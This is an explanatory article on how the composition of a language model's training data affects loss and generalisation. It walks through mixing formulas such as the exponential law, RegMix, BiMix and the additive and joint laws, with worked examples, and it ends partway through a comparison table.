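# Data mixture laws: how the composition of training data shapes generalisation across domains

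## What is a training mixture, and how is its effect on a model measured?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. During training it processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions slightly. The text comes from many sources, such as crawled web pages, public code and scientific papers. A developer can pay for only so many tokens, so every token of code takes the place of a token of something else. The training mixture is how the developer divides that budget among kinds of data. Developers of image models face the same choice with photographs, drawings and captions.

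The Allen Institute for AI had to choose how much of each source to use when training Olmo 3, a family of language models with openly published training data. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists 8.14 trillion tokens of web pages, 972 billion tokens of academic documents, 137 billion tokens of code and three smaller sources. The institute planned to train on about 6 trillion tokens. Code would have made up about 1.5% of them if the institute had sampled each source in proportion to its size. It raised code to 6.9%, which meant using the same code about three times, and academic documents to 13.6%. Web text fell from 87% of the collection to 76% of the training data.

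Such shifts can matter a good deal. In *Olmix*, a study of mixing methods for the same project, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. With their best mixture, models reached the same final performance as with proportional sampling in about a third as many training steps.

### Domains and mixtures

A domain is a group of data that receives a single share of the budget. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, stress that a text does not inherently belong to a domain. People partition the data into domains, usually by source or topic, or a clustering program does it. The partition matters because all examples in a domain share one weight. If "web pages" is a single domain, no setting of the weights can favour good web pages over bad ones.

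With K domains, the mixture is a list of K numbers, h = (h_1, ..., h_K), none of them negative, that sum to one. Mathematicians call the set of all such lists a simplex. For three domains it is a triangle: each corner stands for training on one domain alone, and the centre for equal shares. Leaving out Olmo 3's small sources and rescaling, its mixture of web text, papers and code was roughly h = (0.79, 0.14, 0.07). A run of D tokens then contains about h_i × D tokens from domain i, and the distribution of the training data is a blend of the separate domains:

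p_h(x) = h_1 p_1(x) + h_2 p_2(x) + ... + h_K p_K(x)

Here p_i(x) is the probability of drawing example x from domain i.

Developers can apply these weights in two ways. Sampling draws each training example from domain i with probability h_i. Loss weighting leaves the sampled data unchanged and multiplies the training error on domain i's examples by a factor.

The two default mixtures are the uniform mixture, which gives each of the K domains a share of 1/K, and the natural mixture, which gives each domain a share proportional to its size. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), describes both as strong baselines that need almost no extra computation. They differ sharply in how often they repeat data. If domain i holds T_i tokens, the run passes over it h_i × D / T_i times, which is its repetition rate. Under the natural mixture, this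 rate is the same for every domain. Under a uniform mixture of Olmo 3's three main sources, with D at 6 trillion, each source would supply 2 trillion tokens, so the run would pass over the code almost fifteen times and leave three quarters of the web pages unused.

Many mixtures are possible besides these defaults. If a developer sets shares in steps of a tenth, three domains allow 66 mixtures and seven allow 8,008. The Olmix study split its web data into 24 topics, and that many domains would allow more than 92 million mixtures. Nobody can train a model on each one, so researchers look for formulas that predict the result.

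### Loss and target weights

The usual measure of a model on a domain is its loss, L_i. The developer holds back some text from domain i and runs the model over it. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability. For a text of n tokens,

L_i = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_{t−1})

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero, and one that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.3. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of 10, the same as guessing among ten equally likely tokens. To compare models that split text into tokens differently, researchers often use bits per byte, which is the total loss, calculated with base-2 logarithms, divided by the length of the text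 in bytes.

Some kinds of text are more predictable than others, so a lower loss on code than on web pages does not show that a model is better at code. L_i is good for comparing two models on the same domain.

A finished model has to do well on several domains at once, and someone must decide how much each one counts. The target weights w = (w_1, ..., w_K) record that decision, and the quantity to minimise is

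L_w = w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2 + ... + w_K L_K

Suppose model A has losses of 2.4 on web text, 2.0 on papers and 1.2 on code, while model B has 2.5, 2.0 and 1.0. For a general assistant with weights w = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), A is better, with a weighted loss of 2.24 against 2.30. For a programming tool with w = (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), B is better, with 1.40 against 1.52. The best mixture therefore depends on w. Some developers replace the weighted sum with the highest loss on any single domain, which guards against neglecting a small domain.

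The weights h give each domain's share of the training data. The developer chooses the weights w separately, according to how much performance on each domain matters, and may give weight to a domain whose training share h_i is zero.

### Why a lower loss need not mean a higher benchmark score

Developers mostly measure a mixture's effect by loss, which *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a surrogate for performance on the tasks people care about. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, are meant to measure that performance. Loss averages over every token of a text, including boilerplate, whereas the answer to a benchmark question depends on a few tokens, and accuracy changes only when the right answer becomes more likely than a wrong one.

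Loss and benchmark scores usually improve together when the composition of the data stays fixed. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that reductions in loss carried over to benchmark scores when they varied model size and the amount of data but not its composition. Loss and accuracy can still rank models differently. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight versions of a small model. Every version trained with altered copies of its data beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0%, but ranking the versions by loss gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Further training can weaken the relationship more. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), two versions of a one-billion-parameter model finished their main training with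 losses of 2.62 and 2.71, slightly worse than a third version's 2.61, but both did noticeably better than the third after further training on reasoning problems.

Changing the training mixture systematically changes how a model's loss on general text relates to its benchmark performance. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) took more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are snapshots of models saved during training, and plotted each one's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Models trained on the same data fell along nearly the same curve, even when they differed in size or architecture, while models trained on different data fell along different curves. Two models with equal loss on web text can therefore differ on benchmarks because of their training data, which makes a single loss figure especially unreliable for comparing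 mixtures.

In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained four models of seven billion parameters on the same seven text domains in different proportions. One mixture was meant to give the lowest average loss over those domains, and it did. Another was meant to give the lowest loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset from outside the training data. The model trained on the OpenHermes mixture scored 37 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 32 for the first mixture and 25 for the natural mixture. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the natural mixture scored 43 and the OpenHermes mixture 40. Loss was still a useful guide in this experiment, but a good deal depended on which text the researchers measured it on.

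Small models often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so accuracy cannot be used to compare mixtures. Olmo 3 and Olmix therefore use the model's loss on the correct benchmark answers, measured in bits per byte.

### The scaling law that ignores composition

Long before anyone fitted formulas to mixtures, researchers had formulas for size. The standard one, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022 and which often goes by the name of their model, Chinchilla, is

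L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, partly because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates set by α and β. Researchers estimate the five constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula to their losses.

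Qin and colleagues fitted the constants on Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 training data, using models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They found E = 1.35, A = 205, α = 0.283, B = 16,597 and β = 0.435. For a model with 600 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, the size penalty is 0.67 and the data penalty is 0.46. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 2.48, or a perplexity of about 12. Halving only the data raises the predicted loss to 2.64, and halving only the model size raises it to 2.63. The typical error of the fit is about 4%. Studies of mixtures usually report such errors as a mean relative error (MRE), the average gap between predicted and observed loss as a percentage of the observed loss.

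D in this formula counts tokens regardless of their source, so thirty billion tokens of code and thirty billion tokens of encyclopedia articles give the same D. The mixture affects the result only through the five constants, which the researchers fitted on one particular blend of data. If h changes, the constants may change too, and the formula cannot be used to predict by how much. The law also assumes that every token is new. Qin and colleagues relax that assumption by counting a repeated token as some fraction of a fresh one, a fraction that falls as models grow and data becomes more plentiful, but they still hold the blend constant. A law for mixtures has to make the loss on each domain a function of h as well, L_i(N, D, h).

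### Three tests that are easy to confuse

People use "generalising across domains" to mean quite different things. The mildest test uses covered domains, those with examples in the training mixture, but in new proportions. In the seven-domain experiment, for example, the researchers trained a model on the natural mixture, which consisted mostly of whatever data was plentiful, and then judged it on the plain average over all seven domains.

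A harder test combines factors from the training data in new ways. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that matches images with captions. In its example, the training data includes photographs of cats and dogs and sketches of cats, but no sketches of dogs. The model is then tested on sketches of dogs.

The hardest test uses a domain that is absent from the training data. In the pet example, the developer would remove every sketch from training and then test the model on sketches.

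A model's result on one of these tests is a poor guide to its result on another. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained image generators from scratch to draw circles of a requested size at a requested position, using 75% of the possible pairings of size and position. On the held-back pairings, the position was right every time and the size was right 99.7% of the time. Accuracy on size fell to 22% for sizes outside the training range, and accuracy on position fell to 4% for positions outside it. When only 25% of the pairings were used in training, accuracy on size for held-back pairings was also much lower, at 46%.

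Whether a test domain counts as covered also depends on how the data is divided into domains. Suppose the training data includes sketches but no sketched dogs. Sketched dogs then belong to a covered domain if domains are image styles, but form an uncovered one if domains are pairs of style and animal. Even a domain with a training share of zero may be present in the training data, since a mixture with no code domain may still contain a great deal of code on its web pages. This is domain contamination, the presence in training of the kind of example that a test treats as unseen. Outsiders usually cannot check for it in commercial language models. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that when the training set is largely unknown, a high score may come from real generalisation or from test combinations that were in the training data.

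## Should the training mixture match the mixture the model will be tested on?

If the domains neither help nor hurt each other, matching the training mixture h to the target weights w is almost never the best use of a limited number of training tokens. The best mixture usually moves some tokens from the large domains to the small ones. Depending on how the model learns, this can save anything from a few per cent of the training data to more than half of it, compared with h = w.

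Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, illustrate this with an exam. Ninety per cent of it covers European history and 10% covers Chinese history. A student has 100 hours, finds the topics equally hard, and learns nothing about one by studying the other. Suppose that n hours on a topic leave an error rate of 1/n on it. If the student spends a share h_1 of the time on European history, the expected error on the exam is

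L_w = 0.9/(100 h_1) + 0.1/(100 (1 − h_1))

A student who matches the exam spends 90 hours on one part and 10 on the other, which gives an error of 0.9/90 + 0.1/10 = 2.0%. Splitting the same 100 hours 75 to 25 lowers the error to 0.9/75 + 0.1/25 = 1.6%. With the 75/25 split, 80 hours of study gives the same 2.0% error as 100 hours split 90/10.

The reason is diminishing returns. At 90/10, one more hour of European history would lower the expected error by 0.011 percentage points. One more hour of Chinese history would lower it by 0.091 points, even though the topic is only a tenth of the exam, because the student has studied it so little. Moving hours to Chinese history therefore reduces the error until an extra hour would help equally in either topic. Moving too many cancels the gain, and a 50/50 split gives 2.0%, the same as 90/10. The error hardly changes near the best split, staying below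 1.63% from 70/30 to 80/20, so a rough guess at the optimum is good enough.

### The allocation rule

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let the loss on domain i fall as A/(h_i D)^a, where h_i D is the number of tokens from that domain, and let A and a be the same for every domain. One more token from domain i then lowers L_w by about

a A w_i / (h_i D)^(1+a)

This quantity must be equal across domains at the best mixture, since otherwise the developer could gain by moving a token from one domain to another. Only w_i and h_i differ between domains, so w_i / h_i^(1+a) must be constant. Therefore h_i is proportional to w_i^(1/(1+a)).

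When a = 1, as in the exam, this is a square-root rule, so if the target weights are in the ratio 9 to 1, the best training shares are in the ratio 3 to 1. Smaller values of a bring the best mixture closer to the target. With a = 1/2, the best split for the exam is 81/19, which lowers the error from 12.65% with a matched 90/10 split to 12.29% and saves about 6% of the study time. Language models tend to have small exponents. Qin and colleagues fitted a value of 0.435 on the Olmo 3 data, for which the best split for a 90/10 target is 82/18 and the saving is about 4%.

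The saving is larger when the test contains many small domains. Medvedev and colleagues consider one majority domain with 70% of the target weight and 99 minority domains that share the rest equally, with a = 0.28. The best mixture cuts the majority's share of training from 70% to about 42% and nearly doubles each minority's share, from 0.30% to 0.59%. Medvedev and colleagues put the saving at about 25% of the data, but their exact formula gives about 20% for this case and at most 24%, when the majority has about 87% of the weight.

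Domains also differ in how hard they are and how fast a model learns them. If only the constant A differs, w_i A_i replaces w_i in the rule, so a harder domain gets more data. If the exponents differ, the best mixture depends on the budget. The model improves faster on a domain with a larger exponent, and that domain's best share shrinks as D grows. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.5, a thousandfold increase in D cuts the faster domain's share to about 40% of what it was. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows that a developer who wants the best total mixture at every point of a run must weight the newest tokens even further towards the slow domains than the total.

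In the power-law model, training on the best mixture instead of the matched one lowers the constant in front of the loss but doesn't change the rate at which it falls. When the exponents are equal, the loss is proportional to D^(−a) for both mixtures, so matching needs the same percentage of extra data at every scale to reach the same loss. In the exam example, matching takes 25% more hours, whether the student has a hundred hours or a million.

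### Memorising facts

Some knowledge does not improve gradually. A model either has seen the capital of a country or has not. Medvedev and colleagues model this case by treating each fact as its own domain, with an error of 1 until the fact first appears in training and 0 from then on. After D examples, the probability that fact i has never appeared is (1 − h_i)^D, so the expected loss is

L_w = Σ w_i (1 − h_i)^D

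Further copies of a known fact are worthless here, and matched training spends much of its budget on them. The best mixture is

h_i = max(0, 1 − c × w_i^(−1/(D−1)))

where c is the constant that makes the shares sum to one. If the budget is small, this mixture ignores the rarest facts. As the budget grows it takes them in and becomes nearly flat.

Suppose four facts make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of a test. With two training examples, the best plan is to draw the commonest fact with probability 62.5%, the next with probability 37.5%, and the other two never. With twenty examples the best shares are 29%, 27%, 24% and 20%. The expected share of the test that the model gets right is:

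| Training mixture | After 2 examples | After 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the test | 57.5% | 97.6% |
| Equal shares | 43.8% | 99.7% |
| Best for that budget | 61.3% | 99.8% |

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, finds the same reversal in a very similar model that also allows for forgetting. Matching the training mixture to the test mixture works better than equal shares when training is short, but nearly equal shares work better when it is long.

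When there is a long tail of rare facts, a mismatched training mixture improves the rate at which loss falls with more data, as well as the constant factor. Medvedev and colleagues let the frequency of the i-th most common fact fall as i^(−1.5) and assume at least as many facts as training examples, D. The loss then falls as D^(−1/3) under matched training and as D^(−1/2) under the best mixture. Cutting the loss to a tenth therefore takes a thousand times as much data with matched training and a hundred times as much with the best mixture. The best mixture does better because it covers more of the rare facts. A matched run of a million examples covers roughly the ten thousand most common facts, because anything rarer is unlikely to come up, while the best mixture spreads the same million examples over several hundred thousand facts.

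A more general theorem covers both the power-law and memorisation models. Matching can be optimal only if, at h = w, one more token from any domain would reduce the overall test loss by the same amount. For this to hold across the whole range of possible targets, each domain's loss would have to fall by a fixed amount every time its data doubles, which would make the loss infinite with no data. Expected losses in this setting are finite, so Medvedev and colleagues could prove that, with three or more independent domains, at least one of which improves with data, matching has zero probability of being optimal for a target picked at random. It is still optimal in special cases, such as identical domains with equal weights. The theorem does not apply to two domains, where matching can be optimal for every target, as it is with two facts and two training examples. The theorem also doesn't guarantee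 a minimum gain from using a different mixture, so the gain may be too small to matter.

### An experiment with chains of skills

Medvedev and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model of about 50 million parameters. They invented 100,000 skills, each with a made-up name and a random rule that turns one digit into another. A test problem gives a starting digit and a chain of skill names, and the model has to apply the skills in order, writing down each intermediate digit. The skills' frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, so some skills appear far more often than others.

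A test made of chains is not strictly a mixture of domains, because each chain uses many skills. But one mistake spoils the answer, so if each step succeeds independently with probability p, a chain of k steps succeeds with probability p^k. To solve 87% of 50-step chains, the model must get 99.7% of the steps right, which requires knowing many rare skills. Raising accuracy on chains is therefore the same problem as raising average accuracy on single skills, weighted by how often each appears.

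The researchers compared two training sets. One contained only chains of 10 to 50 skills, drawn exactly as in the test. The other replaced 30% of them with single-step exercises in which every skill was equally likely. On average over five runs, the model needed 4.1 billion tokens of the matched set to bring its error on 10-skill chains down to 6.5%, but only 1.7 billion of the mismatched set. For 30-skill chains the figures were 4.1 and 1.6 billion at 12% error, and for 50-skill chains 3.8 and 1.8 billion at 13%.

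A saving of more than half is much larger than anything in the power-law examples. We would expect this from the memorisation model, since each skill is essentially a small table to memorise. But the mismatched training set has short, isolated exercises as well as different skill frequencies, and such exercises may be easier to learn from than long chains. A third run, with single-step exercises drawn at the test frequencies, would have separated the two effects.

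### Mismatch without domains

Researchers had found benefits from mismatch before anyone applied the idea to mixtures. *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* (González and Abu-Mostafa, 2015) covers ordinary supervised learning, where the question is which inputs to label. González's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning* (2015), gives a fuller account. It describes a simulation with 31 probability distributions over the interval from −1 to 1, each used in turn for training and for testing. For each pair, the simulation drew 1,000 random target functions and 100 data sets. In 14% of the pairs, a mismatched training distribution gave a lower error than a matched one in most runs. In a regression version, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, the figure was 21% with 500 training points and 30% with 100.

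Mismatch sometimes helped, but in most pairs it did not. Where it helped, the effect could be tiny. In one regression example, the test points follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the training points are spread evenly over almost the whole interval. The error with mismatched training is 1.0429 times the variance of the noise, against 1.0440 with matched training. Most of that error is noise that no training could remove, and the mismatch removes about 2.5% of the rest. An even spread helps because points far apart determine a fitted curve more precisely than points bunched in the middle. The analysis assumes a linear model on a fixed set of features and averages over many possible target functions. González calls the best training distribution for a given test distribution its dual distribution.

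Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, extended the analysis to kernel regression, a method that predicts the label of a new example from its similarity to the training examples. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression under certain conditions. They derived a formula for the average test error when training and test distributions differ. The formula has an extra term for the mismatch, which can be positive or negative, so a mismatch can raise or lower the error. Because the formula is differentiable, they could use gradient descent to search for the best training distribution.

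Canatar and colleagues optimised the training distribution for images of handwritten eights and nines, using 30 training examples and a test that drew every image equally often. The best distribution favoured typical digits, close to the average of their class, and beat uniform sampling. With more training examples the best distribution became flatter, and the one tuned for 30 could do worse than uniform sampling. This resembles the memorisation model, where a small training set works best when it concentrates on a few common facts. Canatar and colleagues note that the method needs the exact test distribution, that the derivation uses a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and that the results apply to neural networks only where they behave like kernels.

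All of these results fix a learning method and then vary the data, so mismatch may help only by compensating for a poor method, and a better learner might do best on matched data. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) answers this objection for Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return a single bit. It shows that matching is not always optimal, even with the best learner for each training distribution that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

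The proof builds a family of functions, each with its own secret key of n bits. To anyone without the key, a function's output looks random on nearly every input, but on n special inputs it returns the bits of the key. If the test draws inputs uniformly, training on the same distribution almost never includes a special input. For n = 100, the chance is about one in 10^28 per example. Training only on the special inputs reveals the key, and the learner can then compute the function everywhere.

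Mismatch helps here by making the problem computationally feasible. A learner with unlimited computing time could identify the function from a modest number of ordinary examples. Pérez-Guijarro notes that the construction depends on a few examples being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural cases exist.

*Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) gives a less contrived example, the parity function. Each input is a list of values that are +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the values at some hidden set of positions. On uniformly random inputs, no single position is correlated with the answer, and researchers widely believe that finding the hidden set from noisy answers takes an impractical amount of computation. Learning becomes practical if half of the training inputs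 are drawn so that nearly every value is +1. In those inputs, a −1 at a hidden position usually makes the answer −1, while a −1 elsewhere has no effect. A simple algorithm can find the hidden positions from these correlations, and its result is correct on uniform inputs too. In the experiments, a small neural network with standard training also learned parities this way.

### What independence leaves out

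The exam calculation assumes that topics do not affect each other. In a language model, all domains share the same parameters, so training on one can raise or lower the loss on another. Medvedev and colleagues acknowledge that these effects probably dominate in the experiments on real text.

Transfer between domains does not change the best h if the loss on each domain has two parts, one that depends on the total number of tokens from all domains and one that depends only on the domain's own tokens. The mixture cannot change the part that depends on the total. Other forms of transfer can change the best h a great deal, because tokens from some domains may help the model on the rest more than tokens from others do. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a second domain can increase the rate at which the loss falls in a regression model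 whose domains all follow one underlying function. Theories in which domains share skills, such as the one in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), are meant to predict the best mixture in such cases.

Sharing a model across domains can also make matching the best choice again. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple linear classifier that learns from two domains with different labelling rules. No single classifier can satisfy both rules, so the mixture determines which mistakes it makes. When the two domains had equal test weights but one was noisier, extra data from the noisier domain lowered the loss at small budgets. This advantage faded as the data grew, and the 50/50 mixture became best. Matching (h = w) was also best at large budgets when the test weights were unequal. In general, with unlimited data and h = w, training minimises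 L_w itself, so no other mixture can do better.

This is consistent with the exam result, where any mixture that gives both topics some time eventually brings the error to zero, and the better split only gets there sooner. Wang and colleagues call such a gain acceleration, and distinguish it from advancement, which improves the best result a model can reach. They argue that advancement requires a gap between the default training mixture and the target. The distinction matters less for a long tail of facts, since a training run may end before the better split's advantage fades.

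The researchers then trained language models on SlimPajama, text from seven sources, with equal target weights. The uniform mixture, which matches that target, reached an average perplexity of 19.71, with an uncertainty of 0.17. Five methods that optimise the mixture scored between 19.66 and 20.17, so none clearly improved the average. They did shift performance between sources. One of them lowered perplexity on web pages from 49.7 to 42.4 but raised it on code from 5.2 to 6.7. The much larger gain in the Olmix study was measured against a different baseline, the natural mixture, which nobody had chosen to match the evaluation benchmarks.

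## How do data mixing laws predict loss from proportions?

A data mixing law is a formula that gives the loss on a domain as a function of the training mixture. Researchers train a few dozen small models on different mixtures, fit the formula's constants to the observed losses, and then calculate the loss for untried mixtures. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) named the approach in *Data Mixing Laws* and argued that it should work because a share always lies between 0 and 1, so predicting the loss for a new mixture mostly means interpolating between mixtures already tried. Many different formulas can interpolate well, so a close fit at one scale is weak evidence that a formula has the right shape. Predicting the loss of a model much larger than any in the fit is a harder test.

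The procedure is much the same for every formula:

1. Choose a set of mixtures spread over the simplex.
2. Train a small model on each mixture and measure its loss on every domain of interest.
3. For each domain, search for the constants that bring the formula's predictions closest to the observed losses.
4. Add up the fitted formulas with the target weights w to get L_w as a function of h, and find the h that minimises it. A common method starts from equal shares, repeatedly raises the shares whose increase would lower L_w most, and rescales the list so that it still sums to one.
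5. Train the large model on that mixture.

The formulas differ in whether they include the number of tokens D and the number of parameters N, which determines whether the best mixture they predict can change as the budget grows.

### Formulas for a single scale

Ye and colleagues began with GitHub code and Pile-CC web pages, two domains of the Pile, which is a public collection of text from 22 sources. They trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, with code making up between 25% and 75% of the data. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on each domain, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as the domain's share rose, which means that the loss falls exponentially towards that constant.

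To extend this to more domains, they trained on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages, fitted four candidate formulas to 24 of them and tested the formulas on the other eight. They settled on the exponential law:

L_i(h) = c_i + k_i exp(t_i1 h_1 + t_i2 h_2 + ... + t_iK h_K)

Here c_i is the part of the loss on domain i that no change of mixture can remove, k_i sets the size of the part that depends on the mixture, and t_ij measures how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i. On the eight test mixtures, the law's predictions were off by 0.037 on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web pages. Always predicting the midpoint of the observed losses would have been off by 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10. A formula with a separate exponential for each of the K training domains did about as well, but it needed 2K + 1 constants per target domain, while the single-exponential law needs K + 2.

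Only the differences between the t_ij constants carry information. The shares sum to one, so adding the same number to every t_ij has the same effect as multiplying k_i by a constant. A negative t_ij therefore does not show by itself that domain j helps with domain i, although Ye and colleagues interpret it that way. The fit can show whether a token of code helps with books more than a token of web text would, which is what a developer with a fixed budget needs to know.

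Under the exponential law, the best training mixture for a single-domain target is always a single domain, because the exponent is smallest when the whole budget goes to the training domain with the lowest t_ij. A blend can be best only when the target combines several domains. To predict loss on test sets of unknown composition, Ye and colleagues treated each set as a blend of hidden domains, each with its own exponential, and fitted the hidden domains' weights along with the other parameters. This worked better than using the known domains, provided they assumed at least as many hidden domains as there really were.

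Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, dropped the search for a special formula and used ordinary regression. Their simplest version is linear:

L_i(h) = u_i + v_i1 h_1 + v_i2 h_2 + ... + v_iK h_K

A linear formula predicts the lowest loss when all the training data comes from a single domain. This holds even when the target combines several domains, because a weighted sum of linear formulas is still linear. Liu and colleagues also fitted LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees and can represent curves and interactions between domains.

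RegMix trained 512 models of a million parameters, each on a billion tokens from 17 domains of the Pile. Together these runs used about 2% of the computation needed to train one billion-parameter model. A regression fitted to the results can score a million candidate mixtures in under ten seconds, and RegMix averaged the best hundred to choose the mixture for the large model. It then tested the predictions on 64 billion-parameter models, each trained on 25 billion tokens of a different mixture. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 97% for LightGBM and 88% for a linear regression, so nonlinear effects and interactions between domains matter.

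RegMix predicts only how mixtures rank at large scale. It assumes that the best mixture for a tiny model is also the best for a large one, an assumption Liu and colleagues call rank invariance. In their benchmark comparison, the RegMix mixture averaged 47.3 over 14 tasks, against 45.1 for the mixture that the Pile's creators had chosen by hand. Training on only web pages scored 46.8, so most of the gain came from using more web text.

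### Bringing in the amount of data and the size of the model

Neither formula contains N or D, so a fit holds only at the scale of the runs used to make it. To predict losses at a larger scale, Ye and colleagues trained models of 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of each mixture. They used a scaling law in training steps to predict each model's loss after 100 billion tokens, and then one in model size to predict the loss at a billion parameters. They fitted the exponential law to these billion-parameter predictions. This method allows the best mixture to differ between scales, but the developer has to repeat the extrapolation and the fit for each target scale.

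Ye and colleagues applied the method to RedPajama, the larger collection from which SlimPajama comes, with the Pile as the test set. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the optimised mixture matched the model trained on the default mixture in 73% of the steps. Its final loss would have taken an estimated 48% more steps to reach with the default mixture. To find the optimised mixture, they trained the smallest model on 40 mixtures and the other three sizes on the 20 that gave the most accurate fit, about a hundred runs in total. If every run used the full 30 billion tokens, the search took about six times as much computation as training the final model. Such a search makes sense only for a much larger final run.

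Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, put the amount of data into the formula itself:

L_i(h_i, D) = (A_i / h_i^(a_i)) × (B_i / D^(β_i) + C_i)

The second factor is the usual scaling law for data, with a floor C_i that more tokens cannot remove. The first factor scales the whole loss, including that floor, and shrinks as the domain's own share grows, at a rate set by a_i. Each domain has five constants, however many domains there are, but only four are independent because A_i just rescales B_i and C_i. If a_i equals the same a in every domain, minimising L_w gives a rule like the one for independent domains: h_i is proportional to (w_i F_i)^(1/(1+a)), where F_i is A_i × (B_i/D^(β_i) + C_i). As D grows, F_i falls at a different rate in each domain, so the best mixture changes with D. BiMix has no term for model size.

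Ge and colleagues tested BiMix on the 22 domains of the Pile and the seven of SlimPajama, with models trained on up to about 100 billion tokens. The average error in the predicted final loss was below 0.2%, but this was an easy test because they had fitted the law to the same runs' losses at every earlier checkpoint, five billion tokens apart, and predicted only the last one. They also fitted the law to four mixtures and predicted the loss curves of two others. The fit explained 97% of the variation on the Pile and 99% on SlimPajama, but only 79% for one Pile domain. Much of that variation is the loss falling during training, so the test is weaker evidence of how well BiMix predicts differences between mixtures.

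BiMix uses only the domain's own share, so it treats all other domains as interchangeable. If code makes up 20% of the data, the predicted loss on code is the same whether the rest is mathematics or film subtitles. Shukor and colleagues object to this, and the RegMix runs support their objection. When Liu and colleagues plotted the loss on each domain against its share on logarithmic axes, the points for a mathematics dataset lay near a straight line, as BiMix requires, but those for most other domains were far more scattered. Ge and colleagues saw straight lines, but each line was based on only six mixtures, while the RegMix plots had hundreds.

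### The additive and joint laws

Shukor and colleagues combined mixture, model size and data in one formula. They started from the Chinchilla law and asked which of its five constants depend on the mixture. In the additive law only the floor E does:

L_i(N, D, h) = E_i + 1/(C_i1 h_1^(γ_i1) + ... + C_iK h_K^(γ_iK)) + A_i/N^(α_i) + B_i/D^(β_i)

C_ij measures how useful training domain j is for domain i, and γ_ij sets how quickly its returns diminish. A small γ_ij means that the first few per cent of domain j bring most of the benefit. The mixture appears in a separate term from N and D, so changing the scale changes the loss by the same amount for every mixture, and the best mixture stays the same.

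An invented example with two training domains shows how the mixture term behaves. Suppose the target is code, the training data is code and web text, and h is the share of code. Let the constants C be 4 for code and 1 for web text, and let both exponents be 1/2. The mixture term is then

1/(4√h + √(1 − h))

Training on code alone gives 1/4 = 0.25, and an even split gives 0.283. The term is smallest where the denominator is largest, at 2/√h = 1/(2√(1 − h)), which gives h = 16/17, or about 94% code, and a mixture term of 0.2425. A little web text helps even though the target is pure code, because with an exponent below one the first tokens from any domain add the most to the denominator. The exponential law would put all the training data in one domain. The two formulas can therefore give similar predictions for balanced mixtures and still differ at the edges of the simplex, where a domain's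 share is at or near zero.

If the other terms of the law add up to 2, the predicted loss is 2.2425 for the best mixture and 2.25 for pure code. Pure code is only 0.3% worse than the best mixture, while an even split is 1.8% worse.

In the joint law, the penalties for a finite model and finite data also depend on the mixture:

L_i(N, D, h) = E_i + 1/(C_i1 h_1^(γ_i1) + ... + C_iK h_K^(γ_iK)) + A_i(h)/N^(α_i) + B_i(h)/D^(β_i)

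A_i(h) and B_i(h) are each a weighted sum of the shares raised to a fitted power. Suppose that in the example the data penalty at a small budget is 0.5 for pure code and 0.4 for pure web text, and varies linearly in between. The lower penalty gives web text an extra advantage, which reduces the best share of code from 94% to 69%. As D grows, the data penalty shrinks, and so does this advantage. With Qin and colleagues' data exponent of 0.435, training on 200 times as many tokens cuts the penalty to a tenth and raises the best share of code to 93%.

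| Law | Inputs | Constants per target domain | Does the best mixture depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | h | K + 2 | Only through a new fit at each scale |
| RegMix (linear version) | h | K + 1 | No, by assumption |
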